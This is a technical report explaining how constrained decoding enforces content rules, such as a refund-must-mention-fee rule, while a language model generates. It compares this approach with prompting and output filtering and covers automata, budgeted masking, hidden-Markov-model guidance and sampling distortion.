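# Enforcing logical constraints on content while a language model generates, compared with prompting and output filtering

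## How a language model generates text, and where a guardrail can act

A language model is a program that continues text. Businesses use language models to answer customers and operate other software, and they usually want the output to follow certain rules. For example, a bank's assistant must not promise a loan. A guardrail is any mechanism outside the model's training that keeps its output within stated rules. A developer can build one by stating the rule in the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts to write, or by checking the finished output. A third method, constrained decoding, intervenes while the model is writing so that text that would break the rule never appears.

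### Tokens and decoding

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and run. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary based on the text so far, called the prefix. After "Your refund will arrive within five", the token "days" might have a probability of 0.6 and "business" 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 spread across all the other tokens.

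Decoding is the procedure that picks the next token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "days". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would pick "business" about three times in ten. Beam search keeps several partial texts at once and extends the most probable ones. Each method adds the chosen token to the prefix and repeats until it picks a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. *Imprompt* (2026), a paper on programming with prompts, explains that the model and the decoding method together determine how likely each response is.

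With plain sampling, the probability of a whole output x, made up of tokens x₁ to xₙ, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Much of the technical difficulty in constrained decoding arises because rules generally apply to the whole of x, while decoding chooses one token at a time.

### From text to action

An agent is a language model coupled to software that can carry out actions. The model itself still only generates text. In an example from OpenAI's (2025) guide to the message format that gpt-oss uses, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The developer's instructions list the available functions and the arguments each one takes. The model responds with a tool call, which is text made up of a message header addressed to the function get_current_weather, a short block of JSON (a standard notation for structured data)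 with the location set to San Francisco, and a special token that halts generation.

The application reads the call, runs the function and adds the result to the prefix as a new message. The model then either answers the user or makes another call. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives issuing a refund for a lost order as an example of what a tool might do. The refund isn't issued until the application executes the call, so other software can first inspect the call and block it. Because the call consists of tokens, like any other output, a method that restricts tokens can restrict the call too.

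A model may write several kinds of text in a single turn. For example, gpt-oss puts its reasoning, most of its tool calls and its reply to the user in separate channels. OpenAI advises developers not to show users the reasoning, which does not meet the same safety standards as the reply. A rule about what customers read applies only to the reply, so the guardrail has to track which channel the model is writing in.

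### Format and content, hard and soft

Suppose a customer-service agent issues refunds through a tool. "The call must be a JSON object with an order number and an amount" is a format constraint, because it restricts only the shape of the output. "The amount must not exceed what the customer paid for that order" is a content constraint. A call that refunds $900 on a $90 order can meet the format constraint but violates the content constraint.

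Commercial systems already enforce format during decoding. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a service that takes a JSON schema (a description of the fields an object must have and the type of each) and, at every step, excludes the tokens that would violate it. OpenAI warns that the model can still make mistakes in the values it fills in. A schema can also restrict content modestly, by listing the values that a field may take. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, went further by translating the published specifications of web services into patterns that exclude any address or argument the service does not recognise. The rules that matter here are more demanding still. For example, they may require a particular relation between two parts of a reply, or between a reply and a customer's records.

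Constraints also differ in strictness. A hard constraint is one that no output may violate, while a soft constraint only makes violations less likely. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, define a hard constraint with a function b(x) that equals 1 when the output x satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. Under their definition, a model obeys the constraint if b(x) = 1 for every x to which it gives a probability above zero. Their example is a ban on the token "bad". Further training on text without that token would make it rarer, but the ban would remain soft because standard training never pushes a token's probability to exactly zero. Deleting "bad" from the candidates at each step makes the ban hard. A developer may accept a soft constraint for politeness, where lapses are a matter of degree, but a disclosure required by law calls for a hard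 one.

### One rule, handled in three ways

The running example is a rule for a customer-service assistant: whenever a reply mentions a refund, it must later mention the fee. As an implication:

for every position i: refund(i) → there is a position j > i with fee(j)

Here refund(i) means that the reply mentions a refund at position i, and fee(j) means that it mentions the fee at position j. A reply that never mentions refunds satisfies the rule. "A $5 fee applies to your refund" breaks it because the fee comes before the refund, not after. If a reply mentions refunds four times, one mention of the fee after the last is enough. The rule doesn't forbid any particular word. A later sentence about the fee could still fix any violation, so a violation becomes final only when the reply ends.

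A machine can check the implication only if someone has decided what counts as a mention. A specification, the formal statement of the rules, might define a mention as the word "refund" or one of its variants, but that definition would exclude "we'll put the money back on your card".

With a prompt, the developer writes the rule in ordinary English among the model's instructions and does not change decoding. The instruction becomes part of the prefix, so it shifts the probability of every token that follows, and a capable model may well recognize that money going back on a card is a refund. But the end-of-text token keeps some probability after "Your refund is on its way", so sampling may eventually pick it and end the reply there. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes prompting as control exercised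 before decoding starts, with no active intervention after that. OpenAI likewise tells developers that a schema in the prompt influences the model but does not guarantee that the output will match.

An output filter checks the finished reply. For the refund rule, it could be a few lines of code that find the last mention of a refund and look for the fee after it. If the fee is missing, the filter blocks the reply or sends it back for another attempt, so the customer never sees a reply that failed the check. Because the fee may come in the last sentence, the application has to hold the text back until the model is done, which delays the reply. To catch looser wording, a developer could replace the code with a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. Classifiers also make errors, and as Ramnauth and colleagues note, lowering the threshold for flagging text reduces missed violations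 but increases needless refusals.

During decoding, the check takes place before each token is chosen. In the loop that Maninger and colleagues describe, a completion engine tests every token in the vocabulary to see whether the text so far, with that token added, could still begin a valid text. In a step called masking, tokens that fail get a probability of zero, the remaining probabilities are scaled up to sum to one, and the procedure picks from the remaining tokens. For the refund rule, a program has to remember only whether a refund is still missing its fee, which a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states) can do. While a fee is missing, the mask removes only the end-of-text token. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.7 after "Your refund is on its way", the other tokens' probabilities are scaled up from a total of 0.3 to one, and the reply has to continue.

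The model could still write about delivery times instead of the fee until it hits the length limit, leaving the rule broken. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure in JSON, where a model can keep opening braces until it has no room to close them. The paper's remedy is a stricter mask that accounts for how many tokens remain.

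### A common target

An assistant that sent every customer the sentence "We have cancelled your order" would never break the refund rule. It would also be useless. What a developer wants is a model that obeys the rule and otherwise behaves as it did before, and there is an exact way to write this down. Let C be the constraint and p(x) the probability of the output x from the model without any guardrail. The target is

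p(x | C) = p(x) / Z if x satisfies C, and 0 otherwise

where Z is the total probability of all outputs that satisfy C. In other words p(x | C) is proportional to p(x) among the outputs that satisfy the rule, and the division by Z makes the probabilities sum to one again. This is the conditional distribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer cancels an order and the model has only four possible replies.

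| Reply | p(x) | Satisfies the rule | p(x \| C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We have cancelled your order." | 0.50 | yes | 0.83 |
| "Your refund is on its way, less a $5 fee." | 0.10 | yes | 0.17 |
| "Your refund is on its way." | 0.30 | no | 0 |
| "After a $5 fee, you will get a refund." | 0.10 | no | 0 |

Z is 0.6, the probability that the unconstrained model's output satisfies the rule. The cancellation notice is still five times as likely as the reply with the refund and the fee. *AdapTrack* (2025), a paper on constrained decoding, aims to preserve the ratio of probabilities between any two valid outputs.

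Kim and colleagues show that this distribution is the closest to the original model among all those that never violate the constraint. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old. In the target, that ratio is 1/Z for every permitted output, so the divergence is −ln Z, or about 0.51 in the example. Any strict enforcement therefore has to change the model's distribution more if the model breaks the rule more often unaided.

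All three approaches can be compared with this target. A prompt instruction changes the distribution, but it may leave some probability on forbidden replies and may also change the relative probabilities of permitted ones. A filter that regenerates until a reply passes performs rejection sampling. Masking changes the probabilities at each step, and it takes further analysis to determine whether the resulting distribution over whole replies is p(x | C).

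The table shows that under the target p(x | C), the assistant says nothing about refunds 83 percent of the time, up from 50 percent, so it complies largely by avoiding the subject. Closeness to the target measures only how little a guardrail has disturbed the model, so checking whether the customer got a good answer requires a separate test.

### The terms of the comparison

This report compares the three approaches by whether the rule always holds, how much the output otherwise changes, what resources enforcement requires, who must have access to the model's probabilities, and which rules can be expressed.

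*ChopChop* (2025), which presents a framework for constraints on meaning, provides terms for the first two. Constrained decoding is sound if every output it returns satisfies the constraint, and complete if every output that satisfies the constraint can still occur. Soundness is relative to the specification, so a reply that promises "your money back" and omits the fee can pass a sound system that looks only for the word "refund". OpenAI's current guide to its schema enforcement, *Structured Outputs*, lists two exceptions: the model may refuse a request on safety grounds, and a reply may hit the token limit before it is finished. Completeness is a weak demand, since an output that was common before can become very rare and still be possible. The distance from p(x | C) captures such changes.

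A guardrail can take computing time, delay the user's answer and require someone to write a specification. Keeping these burdens low conflicts with the other aims. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) requires that every sample satisfy the constraint, that the sampling process converge to the true conditional distribution, and that good samples emerge in few steps. Some of these requirements are easy to meet if the others are dropped.

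Prompts and output filters work with any model that a developer can send text to. Masking requires control over the step between the probabilities and the chosen token, which developers have when they run a model such as gpt-oss on their own machines, but not when they use a hosted model. Some providers offer part of this control as a service. OpenAI, for example, lets developers supply a grammar or a regular expression (both are formal descriptions of permitted strings) for the text that a model passes to a custom tool, and enforces it during sampling. Hosted models may not return the probabilities either. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user quotes an error message that they "are not supported with reasoning models", although GPT-5.1 returned some. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user reports that Gemini 3.1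 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although the older 2.5 Flash did. *Day 0 Support*, a page from LiteLLM, which makes software that connects to many providers' models, reports that developers cannot set the temperature, the parameter that controls how random the sampling is, for Claude Opus 5.

Ramnauth and colleagues see a general trade-off between how much a guardrail covers and how strong its guarantees are. A prompt can contain rules such as "be empathetic" or "do not escalate conflict", even though nobody has a formula for either. The refund rule is easy to formalise if a mention means a particular word, but much harder if it means any phrase that a customer would take as a promise of money back.

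## Compiling a content rule into an automaton and masking tokens

Researchers began with rules about particular words. *Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search* (2016) used a finite automaton to make image captions contain required words, with a separate beam of partial captions for each state. In *NeuroLogic Decoding*, Lu, West and colleagues (2020) argued that this soon becomes infeasible, because the automaton needs 2^C states to track C required words. Their method converts a formula such as "(refund or refunds) and not guarantee" into a penalty for each part that a text fails to meet. During beam search, it drops partial texts that have already broken a ban and raises the scores of those that have started a required phrase. On CommonGen, a benchmark that asks for a sentence containing a few given concepts, such as dog, frisbee, catch and throw, the method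 raised the average share of concepts that a fine-tuned GPT-2 included from 82.2 to 97.7 percent. The constraint is still soft, because if no text in the beam meets the whole formula, the method returns one that meets as much of it as possible.

In *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) added a guarantee that the output satisfies a keyword formula. Their system, GeLaTo, included every required concept in all of its CommonGen sentences, compared with 93.9 percent of sentences when they reran NeuroLogic. In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) introduced Ctrl-G, which extends the guarantee to any rule that a finite automaton can express.

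### The refund rule as an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, including a start state and some accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for each pair of current state and token. It reads a text token by token and accepts the text if the last token leads to an accepting state.

If only the words "refund" and "fee" count as mentions, the refund rule needs an automaton with two states. It starts in "nothing owed", which is accepting. The other state, "fee owed", is non-accepting.

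| Current state | After "refund" | After "fee" | After any other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing owed | Fee owed | Nothing owed | Nothing owed |
| Fee owed | Fee owed | Nothing owed | Fee owed |

In the reply "Your refund will arrive minus a fee", with each word as one token, "Your" keeps the automaton in "nothing owed" and "refund" moves it to "fee owed". It stays there until "fee" returns it to "nothing owed" and the reply may end. The reply "A fee applies to your refund" finishes in "fee owed", so the automaton rejects it.

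The automaton stores only its current state, not the text it has read. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) explains that this state carries the whole effect of the prefix. Two replies that have mentioned refunds but not yet the fee are in the same state, whether they have mentioned refunds once or four times, and the rule applies to both identically from then on. Automata suit decoding because the check at each step is a table lookup, however long the text has become.

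A word may span several tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, splits "frisbee" into "fr", "is" and "bee". If a model splits "refund" in two, the automaton needs an extra state to record that the first half has just appeared. Standard string-matching algorithms build these states automatically, and the Ctrl-G paper uses one that covers a list of variants, such as "snow", "snowing" and "snowy". The automaton also has to check word boundaries, because matching only the letters of "fee" would count "We welcome your feedback" as a mention of the fee. GeLaTo avoids such errors by requiring a space, a comma or the end of the text after each keyword.

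### Local masking

Local masking, the simplest way to use the automaton, forbids a token only if no continuation of any length could then reach an accepting state.

The refund automaton has no such state, because one "fee" always moves it from "fee owed" back to "nothing owed". The mask for this rule therefore never removes any token except the end-of-text token.

The length limit can still cut a reply off too soon. Suppose the limit is eight tokens and the model writes "Your refund will arrive by Friday morning at". Each of these words passes the check, but the reply ends in "fee owed". A higher limit makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the mask doesn't steer the model towards mentioning the fee.

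Most deployed systems work this way. Dang and colleagues write that, as far as they know, the open-source tools Outlines and XGrammar and OpenAI's service all mask locally. In *Stay Within Your Bounds*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) compare 14 earlier decoders, eight of which do not account for how many tokens remain. Kato and Tarashima (2026) note in *TruncProof* that software agents often exchange JSON with no human in between, so a truncated message causes a parsing error that can disrupt later steps.

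### Masking within a token budget

The solution is to allow a token only if the rule can still be satisfied within the remaining tokens. Dang and colleagues call this globally constrained decoding, and they compute the mask from two kinds of information.

The backward pass runs before generation starts. Let n be the token limit, and let β_t(s) equal 1 if a text that is in state s after t tokens can reach an accepting state by token n, and 0 otherwise. (Shorter texts count as padded with end-of-text tokens up to length n.) At the limit, β_n(s) is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the rest. The earlier values follow one step at a time:

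β_{t−1}(s) = 1 if some token leads from s to a state s′ with β_t(s′) = 1

During generation, the forward pass records α_t(s, v), which is 1 if the prefix followed by token v puts the automaton in state s. The mask allows v at step t if α_t(s, v) and β_t(s) are both 1 for some state s, meaning that v leads to a state from which the remaining token budget is enough to satisfy the rule.

Return to the limit of eight tokens, and suppose that the model has written six: "Your refund will arrive by Friday". The automaton is in "fee owed". The backward pass gives these values:

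| Tokens written | Tokens left | β for "nothing owed" | β for "fee owed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At step 7, "fee" would lead to "nothing owed" and any other word to "fee owed". Both states have a β of 1 with one token left, so the mask allows every word and removes only the end-of-text token. If the model picks "morning", then at step 8 "fee" still leads to "nothing owed", where β is 1, but every other word leads to "fee owed", where β is now 0. The mask therefore removes every token except "fee".

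If the model had already mentioned the fee by step 8, the same calculation would remove only "refund", because there would be no room left to mention the fee again.

The automaton is stored as three tables of zeros and ones, so a graphics processor can test the whole vocabulary at once. The two kinds of masking were compared on 1,000 requests that required a function call, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a limit of 128 tokens. The automaton for each request accepted only calls that fitted the schemas of the available functions. With four particles (partial texts that a sampler develops in parallel), local masking produced valid JSON calls 95.26 percent of the time, and 16 particles raised this only to 95.40 percent. In a more compact, Python-like notation, local masking reached 98.12 percent with four particles and 99.20 percent with 16. Budgeted masking reached 100 percent in every case.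 Since a locally masked text can always be completed given enough room, the failures must be calls that were still unfinished at token 128.

The idea of using the limit is slightly older. Collura, Tit and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, compute for each state the smallest number of tokens that leads to acceptance, which for the refund rule is 0 in "nothing owed" and 1 in "fee owed". Their decoder discards any token whose new state is further from acceptance than the number of tokens left. It also raises the scores of tokens that bring the text closer to acceptance, and it does so more strongly as the limit approaches. The strength of the push is

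a = a_min + (1 − a_min) · min(1, (d / r)^γ)

where d is the distance to acceptance, r is the number of tokens left, and a_min and γ are settings. At a = 1 a helpful token's score rises to that of the best candidate. With a_min = 0.25 and γ = 1, the push towards "fee" is 0.27 with 32 tokens left, 0.44 with four left and 1 with one left.

*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) reports that a budget mask of this stricter kind had no effect until the last 17 to 38 tokens on the schemas tested, so outputs that finished well within the budget were unchanged. The decoder can also report before it starts that no valid output fits the budget. The paper proves that any looser mask would let some model produce invalid output.

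A developer might instead reserve a fixed number of tokens for finishing the text, but whether that is adequate depends on the rule. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026), which deals with programs that translate sentences into formal representations of their meaning, found that a small reserve was enough in one notation, where closing an unfinished output took at most eight tokens. In another notation, it took up to 40. A reserve large enough for the worst case cuts content from outputs that need fewer tokens to close.

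### Estimating the chance that the rule will be met

In the worked example, the budget mask produced "Your refund will arrive by Friday morning fee", which satisfies the specification but which no customer would understand. A mask of zeros and ones encodes only whether the specification can still be satisfied, so it treats a state from which the model would very likely mention the fee the same as one from which it almost certainly would not. By the time the mask blocks a token, there may be no natural way to finish the sentence.

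The Ctrl-G paper gives an example in which the task was to write a sentence ending in "in the park". Guidance, a tool that only masks tokens, produced text that broke off at "an heavily secured.in the park". Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

What the mask lacks is a probability. For a rule C, the correct probability of the next token follows from Bayes' rule:

p(next token | prefix, C) ∝ p(next token | prefix) · p(C | prefix, next token)

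The first factor comes directly from the language model. The second is the probability that the finished text will satisfy the rule if the model picks this token and then continues as usual. With exact values for both, sampling token by token would produce the target distribution p(x | C), which preserves the model's relative probabilities among texts that satisfy the rule. But computing the second factor exactly requires a sum over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

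Ctrl-G estimates it with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of text model. At every position, a hidden Markov model is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. One table gives the probability of moving from each hidden state to each other one, and a second table gives the probability of each token in each hidden state. To generate text, the model moves to a new hidden state, draws a token from that state's row, and repeats. The states are hidden in the sense that a reader sees only the tokens. If z_t is the hidden state at position t, the probability of a text together with its hidden states is

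p(x, z) = p(z₁) · p(x₁ | z₁) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(x₂ | z₂) · … · p(z_n | z_{n−1}) · p(x_n | z_n)

A hidden Markov model on its own writes poor text. Its advantage is that the past affects the future only through the current hidden state. The chance of satisfying the rule therefore depends on just three things: the hidden state z, the automaton's state s and the number of tokens left. Call this chance u_t(z, s). At the limit it is 1 if s is accepting and 0 if not, and the earlier values again follow by working backwards:

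u_t(z, s) = Σ_{z′} p(z′ | z) · Σ_v p(v | z′) · u_{t+1}(z′, s′)

where s′ is the state that the automaton reaches from s on reading token v. This is the backward pass of budgeted masking with probabilities in place of zeros and ones. With one token left and the fee still missing, for instance, u is simply the probability that the next token is "fee".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has written "Your refund is on its way" and that only three tokens have any probability.

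| Next token | Language model | After local masking | Estimated chance of meeting the rule | Language model × estimate, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "less" | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| "tomorrow" | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| end of text | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Local masking leaves "tomorrow" six times as likely as "less". The estimate makes "less" more likely than "tomorrow", because "less a $5 fee" is an easy way to finish the sentence. The model is therefore more likely to mention the fee while it still fits grammatically.

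To train the hidden Markov model, the developer samples texts from the language model and fits the tables to them. Training doesn't use any rules, so the same hidden Markov model works for any automaton. Earlier methods such as FUDGE and NADO trained a neural classifier to estimate the same chance. They needed new training data for each new family of rules and couldn't guarantee that the output would follow the rule. On CommonGen, FUDGE met the constraint 47 percent of the time.

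The guarantee does not depend on how well the hidden Markov model imitates the language model. As the GeLaTo paper points out, the estimate is exactly zero for any token after which the rule cannot be satisfied, so multiplying the token's probability by the estimate gives zero. A poor imitation makes the text worse, but the text still follows the rule. Replacing every estimate above zero with 1 turns Ctrl-G into purely logical masking.

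In the main experiment, from 2024, Zhang and colleagues paired the open 7-billion-parameter model TULU2-7B with a hidden Markov model that had 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters. They fitted the hidden Markov model to 5 million sampled texts. The 800 test cases came from stories that people had written with GPT-3.5. The systems had to continue a story or fill a gap in it, and most cases also required certain phrases, a word count within a given range, or both. GPT-4 received these constraints in its prompt. Annotators who did not know the constraints rated the writing from 1 to 5.

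| | Ctrl-G, continuation | GPT-4, continuation | Ctrl-G, gap filling | GPT-4, gap filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met the constraints | 100% | 57% | 100% | 36% |
| Average quality rating | 4.08 | 4.40 | 3.67 | 3.44 |
| Met the constraints and rated above 3 | 92% | 56% | 79% | 24% |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations but often ignored instructions about phrases and length. The comparison is weaker evidence about output filtering. Each system generated 128 candidates per case, and GPT-4's most probable candidate was used without checking it against the constraints. A filter that discarded the failures first would probably have narrowed the gap.

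Prompted models have also improved since then. In 2025, Collura and colleagues tested a version of CommonGen in which the concepts have to appear in a given order. Llama 8B with TRIDENT satisfied the constraint every time. With prompting alone, GPT-4o satisfied it 73.9 percent of the time, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, 99.8 percent. On word-order rules of this size, the guaranteed method was therefore 0.2 percentage points better than the best prompted model, although that model was far larger than Llama 8B.

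The hidden Markov model's main weakness is its limited memory of the prefix. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave one the beginning "they fired the coach after just one" and then replaced "coach" with "employee". Its predictions for the next word barely changed, although "season" and "game" fit only the coach. They also prove that the information the prefix can pass to the continuation is at most the logarithm of the number of hidden states, which is 15 bits for Ctrl-G's 32,768 states.

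Their solution is to process the prefix with the language model. A small added component converts the language model's internal representation of the text into probabilities for the current hidden state, which the hidden Markov model uses to predict what follows. The tables stay fixed, so the results of the backward pass can be reused at every step. On CommonGen, this kept constraint satisfaction at 100 percent and raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human-written sentences, from 0.290 to 0.321.

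### What an automaton can and cannot express

The simplest rules require or forbid certain words. Automata can also enforce order, as in the refund rule, and count up to a fixed number, as in "between 20 and 30 words". Standard constructions apply "and", "or" and "not" to automata, or place one pattern after another. TRIDENT lets developers write rules in linear temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "next", "until" and "eventually", and compiles them into automata. In this notation, the refund rule is "always (refund → eventually fee)".

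A fixed list of permitted values also suits this approach. The automaton is a trie, a tree in which entries that begin alike share a branch, and each token narrows the remaining entries. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) applies this to large lists. A developer could use a trie to restrict an agent to the current customer's order numbers. The trie would guarantee that the number is on the list, but not that it belongs to the order the customer asked about.

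No finite automaton can handle nesting of unlimited depth, because matching each closing bracket to an opening one requires a count with no upper bound. A pushdown automaton adds a stack, a memory from which it removes the most recently added item first. The stack makes looking ahead harder because its contents can vary in infinitely many ways. Collura and colleagues therefore compute distances to acceptance only for stacks up to a chosen height, and still guarantee that every output their decoder returns is valid.

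Content rules rarely need deep nesting. The usual difficulty is the size of the automaton. The Ctrl-G paper notes that real outputs have a maximum length, so an automaton can in principle represent any rule. But it may need an enormous number of states. Suppose the refund named at the end of a reply must equal the amount named at the beginning. The automaton can store the first amount only in its state, so it needs at least 100,000 states to cover amounts up to $1,000 in one-cent steps.

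Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, tested 4×4 Sudoku puzzles with a 21-state automaton that enforces the layout of the grid and the numbers already filled in. It leaves out the rule that no number may repeat in a row, column or box, because enforcing it would have required an exponentially larger automaton. With the automaton, the model Dream-7B solved 92.4 percent of the puzzles, up from 36.4 percent. The remaining answers satisfied the automaton but were wrong. In a second puzzle, which asks for a calculation that reaches a target number, the automaton checked both the arithmetic and the target, and accuracy rose from 53.6 to 100 percent. That constraint amounted to the definition of a correct answer, so building the automaton in effect meant solving the puzzle beforehand.

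### How combined rules multiply states

An assistant usually has more than one rule to follow, and giving each rule a separate mask is not safe. Suppose the company also bans the word "fee" and wants "charge" instead, but nobody updates the refund rule. The mask for the refund rule allows "refund" and then prevents the reply from ending without "fee", while the mask for the ban removes "fee". Each mask is correct for its own rule, but a reply that mentions a refund can never finish.

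A combined automaton avoids this. It has one state for each pair of states from the two original automata, and it accepts only if both would accept. In this example, no path leads from "fee owed" to acceptance once "fee" is banned, so even local masking blocks the word "refund" from the start. The assistant then never mentions refunds, and a developer can notice this and fix the conflict.

Combining rules can multiply the number of states in the automaton. The refund rule together with "the reply must contain the order number" needs 2 × 2 = 4 states, and ten such rules can need 2^10 = 1,024. But ten keywords in a fixed order need only 11 states, since the automaton only has to track how many have appeared so far. The TRIDENT paper acknowledges that compiling even a single temporal logic formula can produce an automaton exponentially larger than the formula. Compilation happens once, before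 generation, but the resulting automaton has to fit in memory.

A nondeterministic automaton can need far fewer states than a deterministic one to enforce the same rule. It may have several possible next states for the same state and token, and it accepts a text if at least one path ends in acceptance. Dang and colleagues give the example of a function that takes optional arguments x₁ to xₙ and y₁ to yₙ and requires at least one matching pair, such as x₃ and y₃. A deterministic automaton has to track which x arguments have appeared, and there are 2^n possible combinations. A nondeterministic one can follow a separate path for each pair, so its size grows only in proportion to n. Requirements where one argument makes another necessary are common in the tools that agents use.

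The nondeterministic automaton was also considerably smaller in practice. For the grammar of SQL, the database query language, it had 7,999 states at the character level, compared with 57,263 for the deterministic one. At the token level, where masking takes place, the nondeterministic automaton had 31,858 states, and the computer ran out of memory before it could finish building the deterministic one.

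The forward and backward passes work unchanged with nondeterministic automata because α can mark several states at once. Ctrl-G's algorithm works only with deterministic ones. When Dang and colleagues combine a nondeterministic automaton with a hidden Markov model, a text with two accepting paths counts twice. This skews the probabilities, and the sampling procedure has to correct for it.

### Models that fill in many positions at once

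All of these masks rely on the model writing from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills in several positions at each step, choosing each token independently of the others. Checking each position separately can therefore let invalid text through. If the rule requires a two-character number, "1." and ".1" are both valid, so a point is acceptable in either position, but independent choices can produce "..". Dang and Ermon solve this by sampling all the positions jointly. They weight every path through the automaton by the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens, sum these weights with a backward pass, and draw a complete valid text. This samples exactly from the model's predictions for that step, restricted to texts that the automaton accepts. Sampling exactly from the whole multi-step process under a rule remains intractable. On a set of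 function-calling requests from real users, the method raised the accuracy of Dream-7B from 63.9 to 71.5 percent when the model always took the most probable tokens. With random sampling, accuracy rose from 22.3 to 69.0 percent, largely because only 31.2 percent of the unconstrained calls had been valid.

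## How masking distorts the model's choices, and how sampling corrects it

Masking blocks invalid replies, but it also changes the relative probabilities of the valid ones. A reply can therefore obey the rule and still be a poor sample, because without the mask it would be much less likely than other valid replies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant under the refund rule can open a reply in two ways. The model chooses opening A, "Your refund is on its way", 90 percent of the time, but then mentions the fee in only 1 percent of those replies. It chooses opening B, "Here is how refunds work", 10 percent of the time, and then mentions the fee in 90 percent of those replies. To keep the arithmetic short, treat the opening and the ending as one token each.

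| Opening | Probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Share after masking | Share under p(x \| C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 90% | 9% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 10% | 91% |

Either opening can lead to a valid reply, so the mask does not change the first choice, and 90 percent of replies open with A. At the next step, the mask removes every ending that omits the fee. Those endings had 99 percent of the probability after A, so 90 percent of customers get an ending that the model would have written only 1 percent of the time after that opening.

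The conditional distribution nearly reverses these shares. The products in the table add up to Z = 0.099, the probability that an unconstrained reply satisfies the rule. Dividing each product by Z gives 9 percent for A and 91 percent for B. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the same calculation is correct at every token, not just the first.

### Where the distortion comes from

Let L_t be the share of the probability that the mask keeps at step t. A valid reply x then has the probability

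q(x) = p(x) / (L₁ · L₂ · … · L_n)

under masking, whereas the target divides every valid p(x) by the same number, Z. *AdapTrack* derives the distortion by comparing these products for two valid outputs. In the example, masking divides the replies that open with A by 0.01 and those that open with B by 0.9. It therefore gives the largest boost to the replies in which it had to remove the most.

*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a masking step is exact only if all permitted tokens have the same chance of leading to a valid output. If the model were equally likely to mention the fee after either opening, masking would not distort the choice between them.

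They measured the gap by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same set of outputs. It is 0 for identical distributions, 1 for distributions that share no outputs, and 0.81 in the refund example. For the open model Qwen3-8B on small JSON tasks with 3 to 24 valid strings, the distance between the masked and target distributions ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. It reached 0.996 on strings of balanced brackets, an extreme case because the model on its own had only about a one in ten million chance of writing a valid string.

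Looking one token further ahead does not solve the problem. It reduced the distance by only 14 percent in another bracket test and increased it on some JSON tasks. Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check, doesn't help either. Nie and colleagues show that it reproduces the masked distribution, including its distortion.

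### Rejection sampling as the reference

Rejection sampling draws complete replies from the unconstrained model and returns the first one that satisfies the rule. Each draw produces a given valid reply x with probability p(x), and some valid reply with probability Z. The returned reply is therefore x with probability p(x) / Z, which is exactly p(x | C).

A perfect output filter, one that passes a reply if and only if it meets the specification, also samples exactly from the conditional distribution if retries are unlimited. No form of constrained decoding can be more faithful to the model than that, so its only possible advantage over such a filter is efficiency. This assumes that each retry is a fresh draft from the same prompt. Telling the model what was wrong with its last attempt changes the distribution.

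As Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, a filter needs 1/Z drafts on average for each accepted output. In the example, 9.9 percent of drafts pass, so the average is about ten. The number varies a good deal between requests. After ten drafts, 35 percent of requests still have no valid reply, and it takes 45 drafts to bring that share below 1 percent. A limit on retries leaves some requests unanswered, but it doesn't bias the replies that pass.

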